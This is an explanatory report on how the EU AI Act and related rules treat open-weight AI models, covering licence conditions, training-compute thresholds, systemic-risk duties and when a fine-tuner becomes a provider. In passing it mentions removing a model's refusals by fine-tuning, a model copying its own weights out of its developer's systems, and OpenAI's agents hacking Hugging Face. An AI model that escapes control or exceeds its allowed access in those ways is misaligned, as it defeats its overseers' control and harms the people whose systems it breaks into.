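# How AI laws and export rules treat open-weight models

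## What open-weight models are and where a law can take hold of them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private, and users can reach the model only by sending requests to servers that the developer or a partner runs. Claude, from the US company Anthropic, is closed, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is open-weight. The EU's AI Act, the frontier-model laws of some US states, US export controls and China's rules on generative AI services affect developers of both kinds, but not equally. Legislators sometimes intended the difference, but it often results from a more technical choice about whether a rule applies to a training run, a file or a service.

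The parameters that matter most are the weights, billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer sets them through training, which means feeding the network text, comparing its predictions with the real continuation, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this a very large number of times. The result is a file of weights. According to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*, a compressed version of the largest model from the French company Mistral AI takes up about 610 gigabytes and needs four data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) to run. Anyone can download such a model, but few people can run it at home. The rest depend on a host, a company that loads the weights onto its own servers and gives others access.

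Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data in a comparatively short run. Fine-tuning might teach the model legal drafting, or it might stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* how little effort it takes to remove these refusals, and cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident. A closed developer may also sell fine-tuning, but it runs the training on its own servers and can refuse a customer.

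### Open-weight and open-source

People often call all open-weight models open-source, which is usually inaccurate. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) summarises that definition as requiring that people be able to use, study, modify and share the system, which takes more than the weights.

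The Decoder called Mistral's previous flagship, Large 3, fully open source because of its licence, Apache 2.0, a standard permissive one. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry lists the same licence and the public weights, but no information on the training data. Someone can change Large 3 and sell the result, but they cannot rebuild it or check what data it was trained on.

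Its successor, Large 4, has a more restrictive licence. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, companies may fine-tune the model and use it commercially, but they need a separate commercial licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service. Large 4 is still open-weight because the download is public, but its licence is not free and open-source, since such a licence would let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The EU's exemption for open models depends on the licence as well as on the download.

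### Five acts, from training to service

Large 4 illustrates five acts that a law can regulate: training a model, publishing it, exporting it, hosting it and offering a service with it.

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia GPUs in its own European data centres over roughly two months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. At this stage, open and closed developers look much the same to a regulator because both are training models on large numbers of chips. A rule that applies during training can therefore work before the developer has released anything, and the EU has such a rule. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that providers, the Act's word for those who develop a model and put it on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks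 once a model meets 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) of training compute, or once they expect it to.

Fine-tuning is also training, but done by someone other than the original developer. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission treats whoever modifies a model as a new provider if the change is significant, and assumes it is significant when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than that, so whoever does it would normally not become a provider under this test.

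From 6 October 2026, Mistral offered Large 4 only as a preview through its own programming interface (API). According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, Mistral would monitor access and automatically block malicious requests, while a second, private API let selected security firms and state authorities test the model's cyber capabilities in more depth. Large 4 was in practice a closed model for about three weeks, until Mistral put the weights on Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models, on 29 October.

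Exporting means sending the weights across a border. For a closed model this is a separate step, such as copying the file to a data centre abroad. For an open-weight model it happens together with publication, since a file on a public repository is available to foreigners as soon as it is available at home. (Whether the law counts that upload as an export is another matter.)

Hosting means keeping the weights on a server where other people can run the model. Lautier notes that Microsoft was the first cloud company to do this for Large 4. Offering a service means giving users a working product, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. One company often does both, as Mistral does with its own paid API, but different companies can also do each. For example, a start-up might rent Large 4 from a cloud host and sell a customer-service chatbot built on it. That start-up offers a service even though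 it hasn't trained the model, published the weights or handled the weights file.

### What the developer still controls

Before 29 October Mistral controlled all five acts. Now it controls only what it trains next and what it offers through its own service. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) page, the company marked Large 3 as deprecated on 31 October 2026 and directs customers to Large 4. But anyone who downloaded Large 3 still has it, under a licence that lets them run it and pass it on.

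Mistral can take legal action over unlicensed hosting of Large 4, but it cannot switch the model off. It can refuse a licence to a cloud company that wants to sell access to the model, and a large cloud company will probably respect that. A legal claim is much less useful against an anonymous user or a laboratory in a country whose courts will not help. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were put to Chinese military use even though Meta's licence explicitly prohibited it.

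Mistral has almost no control left over the publication and export of Large 4 itself. It could delete its own upload, but other copies exist, including more heavily compressed versions from a third party, Unsloth. Mistral presents this as an advantage. Its vice-president for science, Pierre Stock, told Journal du Net that cutting off access becomes much harder once the weights have spread across the internet. That will reassure customers who fear losing the model, but it also hinders any authority that wants the model withdrawn.

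The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it and cut off those who misuse it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer could not have seen their requests or banned them.

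### Exemption, non-coverage and equal wording

A rule can treat open models in three ways, and only one of them involves a clause about open models.

A law can exempt open models from a duty that would otherwise apply to them. The AI Act does this in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). Under Article 53(2), a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence need not, for example, keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, unless the model is among the most capable.

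Non-coverage occurs when a rule has no clause about open models, but its threshold or the act it regulates leaves them out. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough test for whether the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models applies. The model must have been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and be able to generate language, images or video. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces one of the Commission's examples, a language model trained with 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. By this test, its developer would have no obligations under that chapter, whether or not it published the weights. A rule can also leave out open models because of the act it regulates. For example, a duty on companies that run public chatbots does not bind a company that only uploads model weights.

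Last, a rule can be worded the same for open and closed models but affect them differently in practice. Under its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) can request from 2 August 2026 that a provider recall a model from the market. This power does not distinguish between open and closed models. A closed developer can comply by shutting the model down on its servers. Mistral could close its API, delete the upload and tell its licensed hosts to stop, but every private copy of Large 4 would still work. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, accepts that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release and encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before release.

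A legislature can delete an exemption, lower a threshold or cover a further act, but redrafting a recall power will not make it reach copies on private disks. To have the same effect on an open model, a rule has to apply earlier, at training or before publication.

### Estimating training compute

Since several of these laws set their thresholds in training compute, a good deal depends on how one estimates it. The usual formula is

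C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that are active for each token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and D is the number of tokens in training. The 6 comes from the way training works. For each token, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the network makes its prediction, which makes two operations, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. The Commission's small example fits: 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

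For Large 4, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) page lists 52 billion active parameters out of 1.05 trillion. Each training token then costs about 312 billion operations. Mistral would have had to train on about 32 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, where the EU presumes systemic risk, and on about 320 trillion to reach 10^26, the figure in US state laws. (Some reports on the preview gave 49 billion active parameters, which moves the two figures to 34 and 340 trillion.)

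Without a token count, the formula can't show whether Large 4 is above or below the EU line, but the hardware allows a rough estimate. Another of the Commission's examples is a model that took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP over 370,000 hours of GPU time on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 1.8 × 10^18 per GPU-hour. At that rate, 3,800 GPUs running for sixty days would perform just under 10^25 operations. Mistral's chips are newer and faster, which would raise the estimate, though any idle time would lower it. The estimate is too rough to show which side of the line the model is on, and news.at found nothing in the company's documents on how Large 4 is classed under the AI Act.

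The N in the formula is 52 billion rather than 1.05 trillion because Large 4 is a mixture of experts. It contains 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only four of them, plus one expert that is always on. Different tokens go to different experts, so nearly all of the trillion parameters are trained over a whole training run. The model can therefore store much more than a 52-billion-parameter model could, while each token requires compute only for the weights it passes through. A dense model of the same total size, in which every token uses every weight, would need about twenty times as much compute per token and would cross 10^25 FLOP after only 1.6 trillion tokens.

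Tom's Hardware compared several such models using an index of general capability from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The last column below shows the formula's result using each model's active parameters.

| Model (developer) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 44 | 16 trillion |
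| Large 4 preview (Mistral) | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 38 | 32 trillion |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 1.0 trillion | 42 billion | 46 | 40 trillion |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 320 billion | 18 billion | 42 | 93 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 39 | 104 trillion |

GLM-5.3-Flash scored higher than the Large 4 preview with about a third of the active parameters, so Z.ai could have trained it on nearly three times as many tokens before reaching the EU compute threshold. The column does not show which of these models stayed below the threshold, but it suggests that such a threshold is a loose proxy for capability and favours developers who use few active parameters.

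The formula can also undercount because it covers only the passes that adjust the weights, whereas the Commission's guidelines ask providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The difference could matter for Large 4, since Mistral credits much of the model's performance to a late training stage in which it practised in hundreds of thousands of simulated environments. Evaluations and safety testing do not count, and neither does the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, such as text that another company has generated with its own model and published.

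## The EU AI Act's open-source exemption, condition by condition

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the AI Act exempt developers of open models from three duties that apply to developers of closed models. The exemption is for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It depends on what the licence allows, whether the developer makes money from access to the model, and what the developer publishes alongside the weights. It does not cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute, which the EU presumes to pose systemic risk.

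A developer needs the exemption only if the Act applies to it. The duties apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, and the European Commission notes that this can include giving the model away. The Act therefore applies to a company that publishes its weights for free and sells services around them. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a university group may not need the exemption.

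### The duties that fall away and the duties that stay

Article 53(2) exempts open developers from two documentation duties that apply to closed developers. The first is to keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission says this documentation covers the model's architecture, training, testing and data, as well as the compute and energy that went into it. The second is to write separate documentation for downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products, explaining what it can do and how to integrate it.

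Article 54(6) exempts qualifying open-source developers outside the EU from having to appoint an authorised representative inside it. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54*, the AI Office can contact the representative instead of the developer on any question of compliance. A representative who has reason to believe that the developer is breaking the rules must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. If an exempt developer is in China or the United States, the AI Office may therefore have nobody inside the EU to contact.

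The duties that stay mostly concern training data. Every provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting the notices by which rightsholders reserve their works from text and data mining. Every provider must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, following the AI Office's template. (The general duty to cooperate with the authorities, in Article 53(3), stays as well.)

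According to recital 102, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the exemption exists because open models can help research, innovation and economic growth, and because a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage has already made the model fairly transparent. The copyright and summary duties still apply because, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an open release does not necessarily reveal what the developer trained the model on or whether it respected copyright.

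This reasoning works better for the downstream documentation than for the file for the authorities. A company that wants to build on an open model can read the published instructions and try the model. The AI Office can also test the published weights, but it can't learn from them how much energy training used or what the developer's own tests found before release.

### What the licence must allow

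Under the guidelines, anyone must be able to obtain the model, use it, modify it and pass it on, including in modified form, without paying. If the licence withholds even one of these rights, the developer has no exemption. The European Commission gives examples of terms that it rejects and terms that it accepts:

| Terms that rule out the exemption | Terms that the Commission accepts |
|---|---|
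| Use for research or non-commercial purposes only | Credit for the developer and a copy of its copyright notice |
| A ban on passing on the model or its components | A duty to pass the model on only under the same or comparable terms |
| An additional licence for companies above a certain number of users | A check on who is downloading, if it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin |
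| A separate commercial licence for specific uses | Proportionate bans on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights |

The last accepted term, safety restrictions, is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The Commission first says that a licence should not restrict use, apart from terms on attribution and distribution. A few paragraphs later it also accepts safety restrictions, provided they are proportionate to the risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A ban on using the model to develop biological weapons would very likely be acceptable, but a ban on any use the developer considers harmful probably would not, since the criterion is the developer's own opinion. Many developers attach a list of prohibited uses that falls between these two, and the Commission gives no example of a list that would be too restrictive.

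The Commission is more lenient here than the Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open-source software does not allow restrictions on the field of use. A model could therefore qualify for the EU exemption under a licence that the Initiative would reject.

### Money and personal data

Article 53(2) does not mention money. The condition comes from recital 103, which can guide a court in interpreting the article but is not itself binding. The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer who wanted to charge for a model and keep the exemption would have to be ready to argue the point in court.

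The Commission defines monetisation much more broadly than charging for the download. It includes charging companies for a model that academics can use for free, and selling support that the model needs in order to work. It also includes offering the model only on the developer's own platform, if users have to pay there or see paid advertisements.

The Commission also treats personal data as payment if people must provide it to get the model, unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from it. A developer could therefore lose the exemption if its download form asks for a name and an employer and its sales team uses the answers.

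The Commission lets developers sell support, plug-ins and premium versions of the model with advanced features without losing the exemption, provided that nobody has to buy them and the free model remains usable. It also disregards payments between microenterprises, the EU's smallest class of company.

### What the developer must publish

The developer has to publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, in a form clear enough for others to run and change the model. The European Commission requires the usage information to cover at least the kinds of input and output, the model's capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build the model into a product, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools.

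The exempt developer still has to prepare much of the documentation that a closed developer owes to downstream providers, but publishes it for everyone. It does not have to publish its training data or training code.

### Four licences, and Large 4

Mistral Large 3 passes the licence test because its permissive Apache 2.0 licence only requires people to keep the notices. It is also free to download. If the model is below 10^25 FLOP, and if Mistral's published description of its architecture and use is detailed enough, Mistral does not have to keep either set of documentation. The lack of public information on the model's training data does not affect the exemption, but it does matter for the public summary of training content, which Mistral must publish under any licence.

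**A ceiling on user numbers.** Meta's Community Licences for Llama 3.3 (December 2024) and Llama 4 (April 2025) let most companies use the models commercially for free. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Only a handful of companies are that large, but the clause still disqualifies the models from the exemption. The Commission lists a requirement for additional licensing above a certain number of monthly users as an example of a disqualifying term.

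**Research only.** In October 2024 Mistral published the weights of Ministral 8B, a small model, under its own research licence. People can download, modify and share the model, but only for non-commercial research, and companies have to buy a commercial licence. The model fails the licence test because its use is restricted. It also fails the test on money, because giving researchers free use while charging companies is a form of dual licensing.

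**A free download with paid hosting.** The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, another standard permissive licence, and also sells access to its models through an API. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for the model on which it built R1. The usual formula puts that model's training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the systemic-risk threshold, not counting the further training that produced R1. The paid API does not affect the exemption, because the Commission objects to paid hosting only when it is the sole way to access the model, and anyone can download R1 and run it elsewhere. R1 should therefore qualify, and DeepSeek, as a company outside the EU, would also not have to appoint an authorised representative.

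Mistral's Large 4, by contrast, falls outside the exemption even if its training compute turns out to be below 10^25 FLOP, because companies need a separate commercial licence to offer it as a service. That requirement is almost word for word the last term in the left-hand column of the table above. Mistral must therefore provide the same documentation for Large 4 as for a closed model.

For the older models, the result makes little practical difference yet. The European Commission gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models into compliance if they were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, as Ministral 8B and R1 were. The Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model, so a newer release may still qualify for the grace period, even under a new name. Mistral released Large 3 and Large 4 after the cut-off date, so Mistral's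 duties for them apply now unless they descend from an earlier training run.

### Open-source systems and Article 2(12)

A separate exemption in Article 2(12) covers AI systems rather than models. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, Large 3 is a model, and a customer-service chatbot built on it is a system. The Act does not apply to systems released under free and open-source licences unless they fall under the prohibitions in Article 5, are high-risk, or have transparency duties under Article 50.

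Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) calls this exemption "surprisingly limited". An open-source tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk, and its provider must meet the same requirements as the seller of a proprietary one. The provider of an open-source chatbot must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. These duties apply even if the tool or chatbot is built on an openly licensed model such as Mistral's Large 3, because Mistral's exemption covers only its own duties as the model's provider.

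The French firm inno3 goes further and describes the exclusion of open systems as largely formal, because the copyright and summary duties remain. But those duties belong to providers of general-purpose models, so inno3 conflates two exemptions. A better argument for the same conclusion is that, according to the European Commission, a system that is neither prohibited nor high-risk nor subject to transparency rules has no requirements to meet under the Act, whatever its licence. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into this group. An open-source spam filter, for example, is exempt under Article 2(12), but a proprietary one would have almost nothing to comply with either.

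The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law that amended the Act, did not change the wording of either exemption. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, shows no changes in Article 53. Article 2(12) has its original wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act.

The Omnibus changed what the exceptions in Article 2(12) cover. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes a new prohibition, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual imagery of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It applies to providers that offer a system for this purpose and to those that place one on the market without reasonable safety measures against it. The provider of an open-source image generator can therefore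 break the law without intending anyone to create such images. It is difficult to determine what counts as a reasonable measure when users can modify the system and remove the safeguards.

The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. The developer of the open-source recruitment tool therefore has another year before that exception has any effect. The Omnibus did not delay the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market after that date.

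The tests for open models have not changed since 2025 either. The European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025 and offers no revised version, although Mayer Brown gives the guidelines two different dates in 2026.

### Restricted models under an open label

Meta has long called its Llama models open source, but the Open Source Initiative has objected since 2023 that the licence does not qualify. The AI Act made this dispute more important, because a developer could now hope for a legal advantage from the label as well as a better reputation.

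Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse made this criticism in *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024). They assessed more than 45 generative AI systems on 14 dimensions of openness, from training data to documentation and licensing. Many of the models that developers called open source were open-weight at best, and many providers withheld information about their training data. They call this open-washing and warn that judging openness by a single feature, such as the licence or access to the weights, makes it easier.

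The European Commission's guidelines, published a year later, deal with part of the problem. The Commission insists on a "truly free and open-source license", and under the guidelines a model's licence must grant all four rights, whatever label the developer uses. Calling Llama open source therefore doesn't qualify Meta for the exemption in Article 53(2).

The critics got much less on training data. A developer can qualify for the exemption without publishing its datasets or training code, so a model like Large 3 can count as open-source under the Act although nobody outside Mistral could rebuild it. The Commission relies on the public summary of training content to fill the gap, but a summary provides far less than the data itself, and some developers have not published one. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August 2026 the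 AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary and had not taken part in its informal talks. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

A developer initially judges for itself whether it meets the conditions, so a false claim could go unnoticed for some time. Companies that build products on the model are the most likely to notice, because they would be missing documentation. They can now report the developer through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened on 31 July, two days before the Commission's power to impose fines took effect.

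## Where the EU exemption ends: models with systemic risk

Developers of free and open-source models lose their exemption under the AI Act if the model is classed as having systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable general-purpose models. They must then prepare both sets of documentation and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative. Article 55 also requires them to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The article has no clause exempting open models, and the European Commission states that these additional duties apply to them. This fits the exemption's main rationale, transparency, because publishing the weights shows people how a model is built but does not make it less dangerous.

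### How a model enters the class

A model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change this threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act.

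The two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission can start before training does. Developers reserve their chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the main training run and to send a notification if the estimate is above the threshold. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how the developer estimated it. It is not an application for permission, and the Act does not require the developer to wait for an answer before publishing the weights.

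A developer can argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the class despite its training compute. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Its best argument is probably that the model is well behind the leaders, because the Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time. It cannot argue that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to fulfil the Article 55 duties. Safeguards would also be a weak argument for an open-weight model, since users can remove many of them.

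If Mistral's Large 4 is above 10^25 FLOP, for example, Mistral could point to the Chinese open models that outscored it. But it would also have to explain its marketing, which presented Large 4 as the strongest open-weight system built outside China, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the class. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII to the Act, include benchmark results and the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.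 Business users are easy to count when they use an API with customer accounts, but harder to count when they download the model, because running it requires no registration.

A designated developer must comply as soon as the Commission notifies it, and can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest. For an open model, designation may well come after the weights are public, too late for precautions before release.

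### Which open models are above the threshold

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The grace period for older models gives Meta until August 2027 to comply. By then the model will be three years old, and Meta would have a good case that it is no longer among the most advanced.

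DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1, on almost as many tokens as Llama. But V3 has far fewer active parameters, so its training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total. DeepSeek still reported that V3's base version beat Llama's on most of the benchmarks it ran. If so, the presumption leaves out the stronger of the two models, which only designation could bring in.

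The usual comparisons of the leading open models of 2026 give active parameters but not training tokens, so the table below shows the compute for two assumed token counts, 15 trillion and 36 trillion. Meta and DeepSeek used roughly 15 trillion tokens for the older models, and 36 trillion is the largest training set among the examples in the Commission's guidelines.

| Model | Active parameters | FLOP if trained on 15 trillion tokens | FLOP if trained on 36 trillion tokens |
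|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 0.94 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 52 billion | 0.47 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42 billion | 0.38 × 10^25 | 0.91 × 10^25 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 billion | 0.16 × 10^25 | 0.39 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16 billion | 0.14 × 10^25 | 0.35 × 10^25 |

Kimi K3 is the most likely of the five to be above the threshold, while the two smallest would stay well below it even if trained on 36 trillion tokens. The real totals could be higher, because the formula can undercount. But a developer that trains a model to imitate a larger one (distillation) does not have to count the compute that went into the larger model.

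The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30% in the developer's best judgement. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25.

With open weights, the AI Office can verify only part of the estimate. It can work out the number of active parameters from the published files, but not how many tokens the developer used. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders that criticises this reliance on developers' own declarations. The signatories, who include several civil society groups and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results.

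### The Article 55 duties after publication

Developers can show that they meet the Article 55 duties by following the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice. The European Commission expects signatories to provide a framework describing their general approach to systemic risk and a report on each model. Under the Code, the model report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office might therefore receive the report on an open model on the day the weights become public, too late for its comments to affect the release.

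**Evaluation.** Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluations, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. An open developer can run the same tests before release as a closed one, but it also has to find out what the model can do once someone has trained its refusals away. A closed developer can concentrate on the model as customers will use it, with its refusals and filters in place. The Code supports the extra testing for open models, since it calls for evaluators to draw out a model's capabilities about as well as a realistic attacker could.

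Open weights make independent evaluation easier after release. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, is testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers and, according to Stanciuc, has not asked the developers for special access. Outsiders who want to test a closed model in similar depth need the developer's cooperation.

**Risk mitigation.** Developers must address risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the Code, safeguards should withstand deliberate attacks, such as fine-tuning, and developers should take their release strategy into account. The more convincing reading is that an open model's safeguards have to survive fine-tuning,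 because anyone can fine-tune the model. An open developer might instead read the reference to release strategy as permission to do less, because the developer cannot monitor private copies.

Several of the Code's suggested safeguards only work on a server, such as filtering requests and answers or limiting access to vetted users. An open developer can apply them to its own API and recommend them to hosts, but people who run the model privately can leave them out. The developer can still remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns it, and can choose when to publish. The Code's examples of staged access include withholding the weights at first, as Mistral did with Large 4 for about three weeks.

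Signatories also commit to releasing a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Developers of open-weight models need a larger safety margin because, unlike developers of closed models, they cannot reverse a release that turns out to be a mistake. The European Commission expects developers to keep assessing and reducing risks for as long as the model exists, but after publishing the weights, a developer can do little more than warn users and publish a safer version.

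**Incident reporting.** Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to people's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. The AI Office also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. Under the Code, an initial report is due two to fifteen days after the developer learns that its model was involved, depending on the type of harm.

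Open developers have difficulty finding out about incidents. Reporting linked from Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running those agents itself, but if a criminal group did the same with a private copy of Kimi K3, Moonshot would probably learn about it from the news, if at all. The Code suggests looking at press coverage and making it easy for users and downstream companies to report incidents, which are about the only methods available for private copies.

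**Cybersecurity.** Developers must protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code requires signatories to protect the weights against theft until they publish or securely delete them. An open developer therefore has the same security duties as a closed one during training and testing.

The Code also helps closed developers by exempting signatories from its security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing a model when a better one is free. So when someone publishes a stronger open model, closed developers may lose some of their security duties under the Code, although Article 55 has no such exemption.

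### Which open developers have signed the Code

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). All of these except Anthropic have published the weights of some models, but only Mistral's flagship is open-weight. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, PPC Land reported. xAI, which has published some of its older Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

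A developer that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, non-signatories must explain how they comply by other means, such as by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information and access to their models. They also cannot point to commitments under the Code when the Commission sets a fine. These burdens are mostly administrative, and they matter less to a developer that has no EU office and does not expect the Commission to pursue it.

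### When a modifier becomes the provider

Someone who modifies an open model normally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. For DeepSeek-V3, it is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications are this large today and says it designed the test mainly for the future.

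The Commission chose a relative threshold because a given amount of fine-tuning data requires more compute on a larger model. But modifiers often do not know how much compute the original developer used. If they cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model.

This matters a lot for a model such as Large 4, whose class is not public. Because Large 4 has 52 billion active parameters, a company would reach the higher limit after training it further on about 10.7 trillion tokens, but the lower one after only 107 billion. A company that wants to adapt Large 4 extensively would do well to ask Mistral for the figure.

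The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and training summary only have to cover the modification. But if the original model was in the systemic-risk class, the modified one is presumed to be too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and fulfil all the Article 55 duties. A modifier could also push a model into the class. Suppose a developer publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 3 × 10^24. That is more than a third of the original compute, so the company becomes the provider. The guidelines also count the compute already used to train the weights a developer builds on, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25.

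Much smaller modifications, such as removing a model's refusals, are more worrying. The one-third test is only indicative, and the underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that someone who removes the safeguards from a very capable model has become its provider, although the change would not meet the Commission's own one-third test.

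The guidelines also suggest that the original developer should foresee what small modifications can do, because one of the Commission's reasons for the test is that the developer cannot reasonably foresee how modifications that use more than a third of the original model's training compute will change the risk. If so, the developer of a model with systemic risk has to consider the removal of refusals in its risk assessment before it publishes the weights.

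### Developers in China

The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The European Commission counts first uploading a model to a public repository for download on the EU market as placing it there. The developer, not the repository, is the provider. If Moonshot uploads Kimi K3 to Hugging Face and people in the EU can download it, Moonshot has the same duties as Mistral. If the model is in the systemic-risk class, Moonshot also needs a representative in the EU, whatever the model's licence.

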